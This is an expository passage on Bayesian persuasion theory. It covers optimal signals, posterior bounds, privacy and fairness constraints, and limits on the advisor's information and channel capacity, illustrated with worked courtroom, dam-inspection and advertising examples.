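One message per action is always enough, and Kamenica adds that the advisor never needs more messages than there are states. With two states, the highest point above the prior lies on a line between two points of the graph. So when the judge can choose between a light and a heavy sentence, the prosecutor needs only two of the judge's three possible verdicts. A similar limit holds with a continuum of states and actions. In *Persuasion and Matching*, Kolotilin, Corrao and Wolitzky (2025) study an advisor who always prefers higher actions and a decision-maker who prefers higher actions in higher states and has a single best action at every belief. They prove that some best signal never pools more than two states under one message. In one application, a regulator's stress test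 groups the weakest banks that the regulator wants to receive funding with the strongest banks.

### Checking that a signal is the best

To prove that a signal is optimal, an advisor can start by assigning a number P(ω) to each state, high enough that at every posterior μ the expectation Σ μ(ω) P(ω) is at least v(μ). Any signal's payoff is then at most the average of this expectation over its posteriors. By Bayes plausibility, that average is Σ μ₀(ω) P(ω) for every signal, so a signal that earns exactly this much is optimal. For the prosecutor, let P be 2 for a guilty defendant and 0 for an innocent one. If μ is the probability of guilt, the expectation is 2μ, which is never below his value function, and at the prior it is 0.6. Since his test achieves 0.6, no test can do better. P also measures how many more convictions he would get from one more defendant of each type. One more guilty defendant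 would bring two, that defendant's and an innocent one's, while one more innocent defendant would bring none, because he already has more innocent defendants than he can get convicted.

On the graph, the prices define a straight line (or, with more states, a plane) that touches the concave closure at the prior. Every posterior of an optimal signal lies where this line touches the value function, here at 0 and 0.5. Dworczak and Kolotilin show that suitable prices always exist when there are finitely many states, each with positive prior probability. With infinitely many states, they may not exist, but they do if there is a limit on how steeply the value function changes. The method also gives an exact test for full disclosure. If each state's price is what the advisor earns when the decision-maker is certain of that state, full disclosure is optimal for every prior exactly when no posterior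 is worth more to the advisor than its expected price. A value function can pass this test without being convex, as long as it stays on or below the line joining its values at certainty.

### How hard the best signal is to compute

The linear program has one variable for every pair of a state and an action. That is manageable for two stocks, but with 20 stocks of three possible types each there are about 3.5 billion states. Dughmi and Xu found that the difficulty depends on how the stocks' types are distributed:

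- If all the types are independent draws from one known distribution, an algorithm can find the best signal in time that grows only polynomially with the number of stocks and types. When payoffs are nonnegative, even a crude scheme that labels each stock "high" or "low" separately earns at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best payoff.
- If the types are independent but each stock has its own distribution, computing the advisor's best expected payoff is #P-hard. This means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to problems for which merely finding one is already thought to be intractable.
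- If the types are correlated in any way at all and the advisor can only draw samples from the prior, an algorithm can come within any small ε of the best payoff in polynomial time, provided the investor also follows recommendations that cost her up to ε.

The last result needs both concessions, because Dughmi and Xu prove that no algorithm with a bounded number of samples can guarantee perfect obedience with a near-optimal payoff, or near-perfect obedience with an optimal one. Their hardness result concerns only calculating the best payoff. They leave open whether an advisor could produce the best recommendation for each case as it arises without calculating that payoff.

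### When the advisor has no persuasive power

An advisor who can choose any signal gains nothing exactly when the concave closure V equals the value function v at the prior μ₀.

The decision-maker may already be doing what the advisor wants. If the prior probability of guilt is 0.6, the judge convicts everyone without evidence, and an investigation could only reduce the number of convictions. An advisor can therefore have less persuasive power when the audience is more sympathetic. With a prior of 0.3, lowering the judge's threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 would raise the prosecutor's payoff from 0.6 to 1, but only because the judge would now convict everyone without evidence.

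An advisor cannot change a prior that is certain. A judge who gives guilt a probability of 0 will still give it 0 after any message, because Bayes' rule multiplies that 0 by the message's likelihood.

The parties' interests may also be opposed. For example, a saboteur acting as prosecutor might get 1 when the verdict is wrong and 0 when it is right. With no evidence, the judge acquits everyone and is wrong 30% of the time. Any evidence that changes her verdict makes her wrong less often, so he stays silent. His value function, the smaller of μ and 1 − μ, is concave. He doesn't always like her default verdict, since he would prefer her to convict the innocent, but he can't bring that about with honest evidence.

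Kamenica and Gentzkow cover both the satisfied prosecutor and the saboteur with one definition. Let a₀ be the default action, the one the decision-maker takes at the prior. There is information the advisor would share if, for some belief μ,

v(μ) > Σ μ(ω) w(a₀, ω).

In words, an advisor who privately came to believe μ would rather the decision-maker believe it too than act on the prior. If the advisor's payoff doesn't depend on the state, this just means the advisor prefers some other action to the default.

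Their second definition concerns the decision-maker. Its preference is discrete at the prior if the default action beats every other action by at least some fixed positive amount. With finitely many actions, this means that the decision-maker isn't indifferent between the default and anything else. Kamenica and Gentzkow then prove, for a prior that gives every state positive probability:

1. If there is no information the advisor would share, the advisor gains nothing from persuasion.
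2. If there is such information and the decision-maker's preference is discrete at the prior, the advisor gains.
3. If there are finitely many actions, the preference is discrete at all priors except a set of measure zero.

The first part holds because every message would then lead to an action that the advisor likes no better than the default. The proof of the second part constructs a signal that gains. At a prior of 0.3 the judge strictly prefers to acquit, so she still acquits at 0.29. The prosecutor can split her belief between 0.29 and 0.5. She reaches 0.5 and convicts about 4.8% of the time, and otherwise she acquits, as she would have without the signal. The prosecutor does better than he would by staying silent, though this isn't his best signal. The same construction works when the advisor's payoff depends on the state, because the expected payoff from any one action is linear in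 beliefs, so small changes in belief that leave the action unchanged don't lower that payoff on average.

Sharing is necessary for the advisor to gain, and sharing plus discreteness is sufficient. With sharing but without discreteness, he may or may not gain. Suppose the judge can impose two sentences, the prosecutor values the light one at 0.6 and the heavy one at 1, and the prior is exactly 0.4. She is indifferent between acquittal and the light sentence, and breaks the tie in his favour by choosing the light sentence. He would share evidence that justified the heavy sentence. But any evidence that sometimes raises her belief must sometimes lower it below 0.4, and she would then acquit. The closure equals the value function at this prior, so he gains nothing. If the prior were 0.41, he could lower her belief slightly without causing an acquittal, and could gain 0.01.

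With a continuum of actions, the preference is never discrete, and whether the advisor gains depends on the shape of the value function. A prosecutor facing the judge whose fines are proportional to her belief would share evidence of guilt but gains nothing from persuasion. The lobbyist whose s is above 1/2 also faces a continuum of policies, but gains from full disclosure whenever the prior leaves any doubt about the best policy.

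With finitely many actions, then, an unconstrained advisor who would share some information can almost always gain from persuasion. But Kamenica and Gentzkow note that the gain can become arbitrarily small as the number of actions grows. Suppose the judge rounds the proportional fine down to the nearest hundredth of the maximum. The prosecutor can now gain at nearly every prior by choosing evidence that puts the judge's belief exactly where the fine steps up, but the gain is always less than a hundredth of the maximum fine.

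When only the expected state matters, Kamenica and Gentzkow offer a shortcut for problems with many states. Their method plots the advisor's payoff against the expected state and takes the concave closure of that graph. The advisor gains exactly when the closure is above the payoff at the prior mean, but the closure's height there is only an upper limit on the advisor's average payoff. In the earlier example with equally likely states −1, 0 and 1, suppose the advisor's payoff is the square of the expected state. The closure has a height of 1 at the prior mean of 0, but the best signal, full disclosure, gives an average payoff of only 2/3 because the state is 0 a third of the time.

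### What depends on how ties break

All these results assume that an indifferent decision-maker does what the advisor prefers. Lipnowski and colleagues drop the assumption by adding a second, pessimistic value function, in which ties go against the advisor. The advisor's highest equilibrium payoff is the closure of the usual value function at the prior, and the lowest is the closure of the pessimistic one. Every payoff in between is also possible, a result they credit to Wu (2022) and extend to infinitely many states.

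In their example of a judge indifferent between a life sentence and the death penalty, this range runs from 0 to 0.5. The prosecutor could end up with 0.25, for instance, if his evidence brings her belief to 0.5 half the time and she then chooses life three times in four. He can't improve on this if she would break ties against him after any other signal.

The original prosecutor does not have this problem. His two value functions differ only at a belief of exactly 0.5, and their closures are the same at the prior, so he gets 0.6 in every equilibrium. In equilibrium, the judge must convict when she is indifferent, because otherwise the prosecutor would have no best signal. Lipnowski and colleagues compare her to someone who is offered nothing in a take-it-or-leave-it bargain and accepts in equilibrium.

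The two sentences are duplicates for the judge, and Kamenica suggests in a footnote that duplicates are the only source of trouble. Lipnowski and colleagues have a counterexample, which can be put in medical terms. A free and harmless treatment is equally likely to work or to do nothing. The patient gets 1 from taking it if it works and 0 otherwise, and her doctor loses 1 whenever she takes it. Taking and skipping aren't duplicates, since they give her different payoffs when the treatment works. But skipping is never strictly better, even if she knows the treatment is useless. If she skips it in that case, the doctor reveals whether it works and gets −0.5 on average. If she takes it regardless, he gets −1 whatever he reveals. Charging her a penny for the treatment would remove the ambiguity, because skipping would then be strictly better when she knows it is useless.

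Lipnowski and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions, the advisor's equilibrium payoff is unique for all decision-maker payoffs except a set of measure zero, whatever the prior and the advisor's preferences. So ties seldom make the concave closure a poor measure of what an advisor can achieve.

A more serious problem is that small mistakes, such as getting the threshold slightly wrong, can leave the advisor with nothing. *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response* (Yang and Zhang, 2024) describes a seller whose apples are good with probability 1/3 and who labels every good apple, and 49.9% of bad ones, "probably good". A buyer who gains 1 from a good apple and loses 1 on a bad one buys whenever she sees this label, which is about two-thirds of the time. If her prior is 0.32 instead of 1/3, or a good apple is worth 0.98 to her instead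 of 1, or the seller's randomising device mislabels 50.1% of bad apples, she never buys.

Yang and Zhang therefore let the decision-maker choose any action whose expected payoff is within δ of the best, and look for signals that still work under such choices. In the courtroom, the judge's expected payoff from convicting exceeds that from acquitting by 2μ − 1, so with δ = 0.1 the prosecutor must raise the judge's belief to just above 0.55. His conviction rate falls only from 60% to about 54.5%, and he no longer risks losing every case.

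In larger problems, the safety margin also means that the advisor can no longer rely on the theory's main simplification, which is to recommend a single action with each message, because a message may now leave several actions open. Yang and Zhang give an example with two actions and three states in which an advisor limited to such recommendations gets at most half of what it could. They give efficient algorithms for problems with few states or few actions, but show that no polynomial-time algorithm solves the general problem exactly unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

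## Upper and lower bounds on the posterior

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom example, the prosecutor's best test relies on a message that proves innocence, but evidence is seldom that conclusive. In *Sequential Persuasion Using Limited Experiments*, Ni, Shen and Tang (2023) give several reasons an advisor may be unable to run its ideal experiment. It may lack the technology or the money, the decision-maker may be unable to interpret the results, or a privacy law may limit what the advisor can reveal.

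One way to model such limits is to bound the posterior. Suppose no message can leave the judge's belief in guilt below l or above h. The prior p lies between these bounds because silence leaves her belief at p.

### The concave closure between the bounds

The splitting lemma still applies, but the advisor can choose only posteriors from l to h. Its best payoff is therefore the concave closure of the value function over that interval, evaluated at the prior. The advisor gains from persuasion exactly when this closure is higher than the value function at the prior. *Differentially Private Bayesian Persuasion* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives a version for any number of states, in which a region of permitted posteriors replaces the interval.

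The closure has to be computed using only beliefs between l and h, because cutting off the unbounded closure at l and h can give too high a value. At a prior of 0.3, the prosecutor's unbounded closure has a height of 0.6, but the line that reaches this height starts at a belief of 0. If l is 0.2, the line has to start there instead. It then runs from height 0 at a belief of 0.2 to height 1 at a belief of 0.5, so its height at the prior is only 1/3.

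### How often the decision-maker acts

For a decision with a single threshold t above the prior, the earlier ceiling of p/t allowed posteriors below t to be as low as 0. They must now be at least l. If q is the probability that the posterior ends at or above t, then qt + (1 − q)l can't exceed p, and therefore

q ≤ (p − l)/(t − l) if h is at least t, and q = 0 if h is below t.

When h is at least t, the advisor reaches the ceiling by splitting the prior between l and t. For a prior of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5, it gives:

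| lower bound l | convictions per 100 defendants | guilty people among those acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 33 | 13 |
| 0.25 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 30 |

The last column shows why the lower bound hurts the prosecutor. If the judge's belief can't fall below 0.2, at least a fifth of the defendants she acquits must be guilty. At her threshold of 0.5, each guilty defendant she convicts allows the prosecutor to add one innocent defendant, so he loses two convictions for every guilty defendant she acquits.

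The upper bound h affects the prosecutor only if it falls below the threshold of 0.5. Lowering h from 1 to 0.5 doesn't reduce his chance of a conviction, because he never wants the judge to be surer than that, but lowering it further to 0.49 makes conviction impossible. So a prosecutor who can find only moderately strong evidence of guilt may do perfectly well, as long as he can find very strong evidence of innocence.

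### When the bounds leave no persuasive power

If the threshold is above h, the judge acquits at every belief the prosecutor can induce.

The prosecutor also can't change the judge's belief if l equals the prior, even if h is 1. Posteriors that are all at least 0.3 can average to 0.3 only if they all equal 0.3. So if his investigations can never lower the judge's belief that the defendant is guilty, they can't raise it either. The judge expects every investigation to look bad for the defendant, so a bad result tells her nothing. The same argument applies if h equals the prior.

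Persuasive power can also vanish when l is below the prior and the prosecutor can reach the threshold. Suppose he knows only that the judge's threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.5. She never convicts at a belief below 0.2, always convicts at 0.5 or above, and convicts with probability (μ − 0.2)/0.3 at a belief μ in between. If he stays silent, her belief stays at the prior of 0.3 and she convicts a third of the time.

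Without bounds, he would split her belief between 0 and 0.5 and get a conviction 60% of the time. This works because a belief of 0 is no worse for him than a belief of 0.2. If l is 0.1, he can still raise the conviction rate to 50%. But if l is 0.2, the value function over the remaining interval rises in a straight line and then levels off, so it is concave and no signal does better than silence. Splitting her belief between 0.2 and 0.5, for example, would produce a conviction a third of the time, the same rate as saying nothing.

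With finitely many actions and two states, the earlier test for whether an advisor gains needs only a small change. If the prior is strictly between the bounds and the decision-maker isn't indifferent at the prior, the advisor gains exactly when it would share some belief within the bounds. The signal used in the proof without bounds still works, because it produces only that belief and another very close to the prior, and both are within the bounds.

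### Bounds from limited evidence

The strength of the available evidence determines how far beliefs can move. A message's likelihood ratio is its probability when the defendant is guilty divided by its probability when the defendant is innocent. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of guilt, p/(1 − p), by this ratio. Suppose that no message has a likelihood ratio above L or below 1/L. The posterior odds then lie between the prior odds divided by L and the prior odds multiplied by L. Converting odds back into probabilities gives the bounds:

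l = p / (p + L(1 − p)) and h = pL / (pL + 1 − p).

At a prior of 0.3, the odds of guilt are 3 to 7. The judge convicts at even odds, so the prosecutor needs a likelihood ratio of at least 7/3.

| limit L | lower bound l | upper bound h | highest conviction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0 |
| 7/3 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 42% |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.56 | 47% |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 53% |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.81 | 56% |
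| no limit | 0 | 1 | 60% |

He gains most of his power at once, when L reaches 7/3. Evidence stronger than that helps him only by making his evidence of innocence more convincing, which lowers l.

The best test at L = 3 solves the same linear program as before, with the limit on likelihood ratios added as a constraint. Let x and y be the probabilities that the test recommends convicting a guilty and an innocent defendant, respectively. The judge still obeys "convict" only if 0.3x ≥ 0.7y. The message "acquit" can be at most three times as likely for an innocent defendant as for a guilty one, so 1 − y ≤ 3(1 − x). Both constraints hold with equality at the optimum, which gives x = 7/9 and y = 1/3. This test therefore acquits two in nine guilty defendants, while the unlimited test acquitted none.

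The most accurate test available at L = 3 correctly identifies 75% of guilty defendants and 75% of innocent ones. It moves the judge's belief in guilt to one of the two bounds, 0.125 or 0.5625, and she convicts 40% of the time. Every other permitted signal is a garbling of this test, meaning that adding noise to the test's results could produce it. In *Privacy-Constrained Signals*, Xu and Zhao (2025) prove more generally that the most informative permitted signals lead only to beliefs that are extreme points, which are permitted beliefs that are not averages of other permitted beliefs. With two states, the extreme points are l and h. Adding noise to the most accurate test raises the prosecutor's conviction rate only from 40% to 47%, whereas with unlimited evidence it doubled the rate from 30% to 60%.

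With more than two states, there may be no single most informative signal. Suppose one of three equally likely suspects, A, B and C, committed a crime, and no message can change the odds between any two of them by more than a factor of 3. By a formula of Xu and Zhao, each extreme point of the set of allowed posteriors comes from choosing a group of suspects and tripling their odds relative to the others. A message that points to A gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, while one that points away from C gives about 0.43, 0.43 and 0.14. A signal could use only messages that each point to one suspect, or only messages that each point away from one. Both signals are as informative as the limit allows, and neither is a garbling of the other.

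All these calculations assume that L limits the evidence as a whole. If it limits only each test, the prosecutor can combine several. With L = 2, no single test can produce a conviction, but two can. The first puts the judge at 0.46 in 43% of cases and at 0.18 otherwise. If she is at 0.46, the prosecutor orders a second test, whose errors are independent of the first's given the truth. It moves her to 0.5 in 81% of those cases and back to 0.3 in the rest, so she convicts 35% of the time overall. With enough further tests, he could bring the conviction rate as close to 60% as he liked. Ni and colleagues study such sequences, in which the advisor chooses each experiment after seeing the earlier results. They find cases in which an advisor with limited experiments can do as well as one who can run any experiment. Limiting each piece of evidence separately may therefore do little to limit persuasion.

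### Which decisions an advisor can change

Decision-makers often use the same belief for several decisions, and posterior bounds can prevent the advisor from changing some of those decisions. For example, a town council might rely on an engineering firm to find out whether its dam is unsound. The prior probability that it is unsound is 0.3, and the firm's instruments can't produce evidence with a likelihood ratio beyond 3 in either direction. The council's posterior therefore stays between 0.125 and 0.5625.

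The council has four decisions to make, each with its own threshold t. Acting gives it a payoff of 1 − t if the dam is unsound and −t if the dam is sound, while not acting gives 0. If the council believes the dam is unsound with probability μ, its expected payoff from acting is μ − t.

| decision | threshold | choice without a report | highest probability that a report changes the choice | most the council can gain from a report |
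|---|---|---|---|---|
| install sensors | 0.1 | act | 0 | 0 |
| dig a second spillway | 0.2 | act | 72% | 0.045 |
| reinforce the wall | 0.5 | don't act | 47% | 0.025 |
| move the village below the dam | 0.8 | don't act | 0 | 0 |

An advisor can change only the decisions whose thresholds lie within the bounds. The council will install sensors even after the most reassuring report, and it won't move the village even after the most alarming one. The figure for the wall comes from the earlier formula, (p − l)/(t − l). The figure for the spillway comes from its mirror image, (h − p)/(h − t), because a report has to lower the council's belief to stop that project.

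Now suppose the firm would do the work itself, for fees of 1 for the sensors, 1 for the spillway, 2 for the wall and 6 for moving the village. If it says nothing, it gets the first two jobs and earns 2. With unlimited evidence, it would split the council's belief between 0 and 0.8, get all four jobs 37.5% of the time, and earn 3.75 on average. Within the bounds, its best choice is to split the belief between 0.2 and 0.5, for an average of about 2.67. It then wins the wall contract a third of the time. It could win that contract 47% of the time, but only by sometimes lowering the belief to 0.125 and losing the spillway. The fee for moving the village doesn't affect the firm's choice, however large it is, because the belief can't reach 0.8 within the bounds.

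The firm can't help the council with the sensors or the village either. When one choice is best at every posterior within the bounds, the council makes that choice whatever the report, so its average payoff is the same as it would be without one. Certainty about the dam would be worth 0.07 to the council in the sensor decision and 0.06 in the village decision, but no report the firm can produce is worth anything in either. So if a council protects a decision by restricting the evidence until the firm can't change that decision, it also makes the firm's advice on it worthless.

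When a threshold is strictly within the bounds, the most accurate report improves the council's decision, because the council strictly prefers to act after one message and strictly prefers not to after the other. But the firm prefers a different report, with posteriors of 0.2 and 0.5, which leaves the council no better off than if the firm had said nothing. The council is indifferent about the spillway at 0.2 and about the wall at 0.5, and it doesn't strictly prefer to change a decision at either belief.

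### Constraints on every message

The bounds l and h are examples of ex post constraints, as defined in *Bayesian Persuasion under Ex Ante and Ex Post Constraints* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and Zabarnyi, 2021). An ex post constraint requires f(μ) ≤ c at every posterior μ that the signal can produce, where f is a continuous function and c is a number. An ex ante constraint requires only that the average of f(μ) over those posteriors, weighted by their probabilities, be at most c.

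The difference can be large, as an example from Babichenko and colleagues shows. The prior is 0.5, and the advisor's payoff is 0 at posteriors up to 0.5 and 2μ − 1 at any higher posterior μ. Full disclosure gives the advisor 0.5 on average. If no posterior may exceed 0.55, the advisor does best by splitting the belief between 0 and 0.55, which gives it only about 0.09 on average. A rule that the *average* posterior may not exceed 0.55 would have no effect, because Bayes plausibility already fixes the average at 0.5.

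Babichenko and colleagues credit Rune Tørnoe Vølund with an equivalent model, published in 2018 as *Bayesian Persuasion on Compact Subsets*. Vølund drew on cognitive science and suggested that such constraints might explain how people respond to unwelcome messages. Babichenko and colleagues are more interested in advertising platforms, which have information about web users that advertisers would like before they bid to show them ads.

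Privacy is one reason to restrict what such a platform reveals. Pan and colleagues use differential privacy, a standard from computer science. When the secret is a single yes-or-no fact about one person, differential privacy caps likelihood ratios at L = e^ε, where a smaller ε means stricter privacy. In their example, a seller of advertising space knows whether a user belongs to an advertiser's target group. The prior probability that the user belongs is about 0.475, and the advertiser buys if its posterior is at least 0.5. Without a privacy rule, the seller can make the sale 95% of the time. With ε = 0.1, L is about 1.105, so the highest possible posterior is just short of 0.5 and the seller never makes a sale.

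Pan and colleagues chose the prior to produce this collapse, but they prove that for any threshold and any ε of at most 1, some prior makes the privacy rule reduce the probability of a sale by at least 0.37. A looser standard, which allows small violations of the likelihood-ratio limit, makes the loss considerably smaller. With ε = 0.095 and an allowance of 0.01 for violations, the seller makes the sale about 54% of the time. The looser standard does not set fixed bounds, because the limit on each posterior depends on the others.

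Babichenko and colleagues had argued three years earlier that differential privacy doesn't suit advertising auctions. Differential privacy is meant for publishing statistics about a large population while hiding any one person's data, but a targeted advertisement is supposed to depend on one person's characteristics. The collapse in sales seems to support their objection. They prefer to limit the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior to the posterior, which measures how much the advertiser learns from a message. With two states, this limit also gives the posterior a lower and an upper bound around the prior.

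A privacy rule may also protect only part of what the advisor knows. Xu and Zhao consider a platform that must hide a user's race or gender from an advertiser but may reveal how much she is willing to pay. They show that the platform can construct any most informative permitted signal in two stages. It first releases as much about the protected trait as the rule allows and as little as possible about everything else, then adds information that leaves beliefs about the trait unchanged. If the trait has little to do with the advertiser's decision, even a strict rule may barely reduce the platform's ability to persuade.

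Fairness is another reason to bound the posterior. Babichenko and colleagues discuss advertisements for well-paid jobs, where an advertiser that learns too much about users could exclude women. A regulator could require every posterior to give each group a minimum probability. With two groups and a minimum of 0.2, the bounds are l = 0.2 and h = 0.8. With three groups and a minimum of 0.1, the permitted beliefs form a triangle, and at each corner one group has probability 0.8 and the others have 0.1 each. If the platform wants the advertising slot to go to whoever values it most, its value function is convex, so its best signal produces only the posteriors at the corners.

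None of these constraints increases the number of messages an advisor needs. Babichenko and colleagues prove that, with any number of ex post constraints, some optimal signal uses no more messages than there are states, unless the constraints rule out every signal. If there are finitely many permitted posteriors, finding an optimal signal is a linear program whose unknowns are the probabilities of those posteriors. Bayes plausibility gives one equation per state, and a linear program with k equations has an optimal solution in which at most k unknowns are above zero. An ex post constraint removes posteriors from the program but adds no equations. The full proof must also handle infinitely many possible posteriors.

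The result holds even if the permitted posteriors have gaps. For instance, a court might refuse any evidence that leaves the probability of guilt strictly between 0.4 and 0.6. The prosecutor would then have to aim for 0.6, and could get a conviction half the time with two messages. Xu and Zhao exclude gaps from their model of privacy, arguing that a rule that permits a signal should also permit any less informative one. Without gaps, the advisor can keep using recommended actions as its messages, because merging permitted messages never produces a forbidden posterior.

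Constraints that hold only on average add conditions to the linear program. *Constrained Information Design* (Doval and Skreta, 2021) shows that the advisor may then need as many messages as there are states and constraints combined.

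## Limits on how much information the advisor has or can send

An advisor's own ignorance restricts its signal as a whole, whereas posterior bounds apply to each message separately. If the advisor sees the state only through a noisy test, it can pass on the result or add noise, but it can't remove the test's noise, so its signal must be a garbling of the test.

### A prosecutor with an imperfect test

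Suppose the prosecutor's only evidence is a test that gives the right answer with probability a, whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. After a positive result, the judge's belief in guilt is

0.3a / (0.3a + 0.7(1 − a)).

This reaches 0.5 only if a is at least 0.7. With a less accurate test, the prosecutor never gets a conviction, because no garbling can raise the judge's belief above the level that a positive result produces.

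At 80% accuracy, 100 defendants produce 38 positive results (24 guilty people and 14 innocent) and 62 negative ones (6 guilty and 56 innocent). If the prosecutor reports each result as it is, the judge convicts 38. He gets more convictions with a rule that also reports "guilty" after one in five negative results, chosen at random. He then reports "guilty" for 25.2 guilty and 25.2 innocent defendants on average, so the judge's belief after that report is exactly at her threshold, and she convicts all 50.4.

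| accuracy of the test | judge's belief after a positive result | convictions per 100 if he reports plainly | most convictions he can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.44 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.50 | 42 | 42 |
| 80% | 0.63 | 38 | 50 |
| 90% | 0.79 | 34 | 56 |
| 100% | 1 | 30 | 60 |

Once the test is more than 70% accurate, making it more accurate reduces convictions if the prosecutor simply reports the results, because the test flags fewer innocent people, but it increases the number of convictions he can get by adding noise.

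With two states and two test results, the garblings are all the signals whose posteriors lie between those of the two results, so the formula for posterior bounds gives the same numbers. Tests with more results can be more restrictive than the bounds alone imply. For example, an investigation might settle the case one time in ten and otherwise find nothing. Among 100 defendants, it proves 3 guilty and 7 innocent, and leaves 90 at the prior of 0.3. The posteriors range from 0 to 1, so the bounds alone would allow 60 convictions. But the prosecutor can only combine the 3 proven cases with 7.5 unresolved ones, for 10.5 convictions.

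The advisor can escape these limits if he can repeat the test with independent errors each time. Ni and colleagues show that if a best plan for such a sequence of experiments exists, there is a best plan in which the next experiment depends only on the decision-maker's current belief.

### When the decision-maker gains from a less informed advisor

Ichihashi (2019), in *Limiting Sender's Information in Bayesian Persuasion*, asks whether the decision-maker would be better off if the advisor knew less. In his model, a third party, such as a regulator, chooses the most informative signal the advisor may use. The advisor can pick any garbling of it, and the decision-maker then chooses between two actions.

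A cap of this kind doesn't help the judge. However good or bad his test is, the prosecutor gives her no stronger evidence than he needs, and her verdict is right in 70 cases out of 100. Ichihashi proves that caps never affect the decision-maker's payoff when the advisor prefers the same action in every state.

They can help when the two sides sometimes agree. Take a shop whose product is equally likely to be excellent, mediocre or faulty, with payoffs from one of Ichihashi's examples:

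| | excellent | mediocre | faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| shopper's payoff from buying | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| shop's payoff from selling | 1 | 1 | −1 |

A fully informed shop recommends both excellent and mediocre products. It earns 2/3 on average, while the shopper's gains and losses cancel out. Suppose a regulator lets the shop learn only whether a product is excellent. The shop could still recommend some of the other products, but it expects to gain nothing by selling them because it can't tell the mediocre from the faulty. It therefore recommends only excellent products, and the shop and the shopper each earn 1/3 on average.

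Suppose a signal makes the decision-maker strictly better off than no advice, but the advisor would still prefer a sale after the message "don't buy". The advisor could then send "buy" in a few of those cases instead, and she would still obey, because she strictly preferred buying after that message. In general, then, she can gain only from a signal that recommends actions the advisor would also choose given the same message. The best cap for her is therefore the signal she would design if she supplied the information and the advisor took the action.

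Ichihashi applies this to a product whose value to the buyer, compared with her alternatives, is equally likely to be anywhere between −3 and 2. The seller's payoff from a sale is that value plus 2. Without a cap, the seller recommends the product whenever its value is above −2. The average value is then 0, so the buyer gains nothing. She would like a recommendation only when the value is above 0, but a seller who knew only that the value was below 0 would expect to earn 0.5 from a sale, and so would sometimes recommend the product anyway. The best cap for the buyer lets the seller learn only whether the value is above −1. It gives her 0.3 on average, compared with 0.4 under full disclosure, and lowers the seller's average payoff only from 1.6 to 1.5.

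These results depend on the decision-maker having only two actions, and Ichihashi gives a counterexample with three. If there are only two states, no cap can raise the decision-maker's payoff, however many actions she has.

Restricting the decision-maker's actions can help her even then. *On the benefits of being constrained when receiving signals* (Su, Kempe and Subramanian, 2021) studies a decision-maker who can take the advisor's favourite action only with limited probability. Suppose the prosecutor values convicting a guilty defendant at 1 and an innocent one at 0.9, and the judge may convict at most 40 defendants in 100. If he keeps his usual test, she convicts 40 of the 60 people it flags, half of them innocent, and his payoff is 38. His payoff rises to 39 if his test flags only the 30 guilty defendants and 10 innocent ones, and her verdict is then right in 90 cases instead of 70. Su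 and colleagues prove under very mild conditions that a tighter limit never hurts the decision-maker when there are two states, but it can hurt her when there are more.

### Counting bits

Another kind of limit applies to the amount of information the signal carries on average. The standard measure of uncertainty is entropy, which for a belief μ in guilt is

H(μ) = −μ log₂ μ − (1 − μ) log₂(1 − μ).

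With two possible states, the entropy of a belief is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5 and 0 at certainty. The information in a signal, called mutual information, is the entropy of the prior minus the average entropy of the posteriors.

The judge's prior probability of guilt is 0.3, which has an entropy of 0.88 bits. The prosecutor's best test raises her belief to 0.5 in 60% of cases, leaving 1 bit of uncertainty, and lowers it to 0 in the rest, leaving none. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.6 bits, so the test conveys 0.88 − 0.60 = 0.28 bits. Full disclosure conveys all 0.88 bits but produces half as many convictions.

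In *Persuasion with limited communication capacity*, Le Treust and Tomala (2017) derive a limit on bits from a physical restriction on the channel that carries the advisor's messages. The channel may offer few messages, scramble them at random, or both. Its capacity is the largest number of bits that one use can carry on average.

In their example, a firm wants investors to approve as many projects as possible. Half the projects are good. Approving a good one earns the investors 1 and approving a bad one costs them 7, so they approve only if the probability that a project is good is at least 7/8. With unlimited communication, the firm gets 4/7 of its projects approved, or about 57%. Now suppose the firm has time for only one yes-or-no message for every two projects.

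- If it discusses half the projects and ignores the others, it wins approval for 2/7, or about 29%.
- It could instead send one message about each pair. It says yes whenever both projects are good, one time in six when exactly one is good, and never when both are bad. A yes makes each project good with probability 7/8, and comes up a third of the time, so the approval rate is 33%.
- If it codes its messages across ever larger numbers of projects, the approval rate can approach about 52%.

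The last figure comes from two equations. Let λ be the approval rate and p the investors' belief about a rejected project. Then

1/2 = (7/8)λ + p(1 − λ) and 1/2 = λH(7/8) + (1 − λ)H(p).

The first equation is Bayes plausibility. The second sets the remaining uncertainty to half a bit, because each project starts with one bit of uncertainty and the firm can send only half a bit of information about it. The solution is λ ≈ 0.519 and p ≈ 0.095.

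Le Treust and Tomala prove the general version. If an advisor faces n independent copies of a problem and can use a channel of capacity C a total of k times, its average payoff is at most what the best signal carrying kC/n bits per copy would earn. With enough copies it can get as close to that as it likes. For the prosecutor, the limit works out as follows:

| bits per defendant | highest conviction rate |
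|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7% |
| 0.05 | 28% |
| 0.1 | 42% |
| 0.2 | 56% |
| 0.28 or more | 60% |

The advisor has some persuasive power at any capacity above zero. A message that raises the judge's belief in guilt from 0.3 to 0.5 conveys about 0.126 bits, but he can send it as rarely as he likes. If he sends it with a small probability q, the signal uses only about 0.126q bits on average. A capacity of c bits therefore allows a conviction rate of nearly 8c when c is small.

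An upper bound on the posterior makes persuasion impossible if the decision-maker needs a belief above that bound to act. The engineering firm had no chance of persuading the town council to move the village, because its evidence couldn't raise the council's belief to 0.8. If the firm could produce evidence of any strength but were limited to an average of 0.01 bits, it would succeed about 1.3% of the time.

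Noise in a channel also limits the advisor less than noise in his own evidence. If the prosecutor's test is right 65% of the time, he never gets a conviction. Suppose instead that he knows the truth, but each yes-or-no message reaches the judge correctly only 65% of the time. A single message about a single defendant is still useless to him. But with thousands of defendants and one message for each, he can spread the information across the messages so that errors in some matter little. The channel's capacity is about 0.066 bits per message, which allows a conviction rate of up to 33%.

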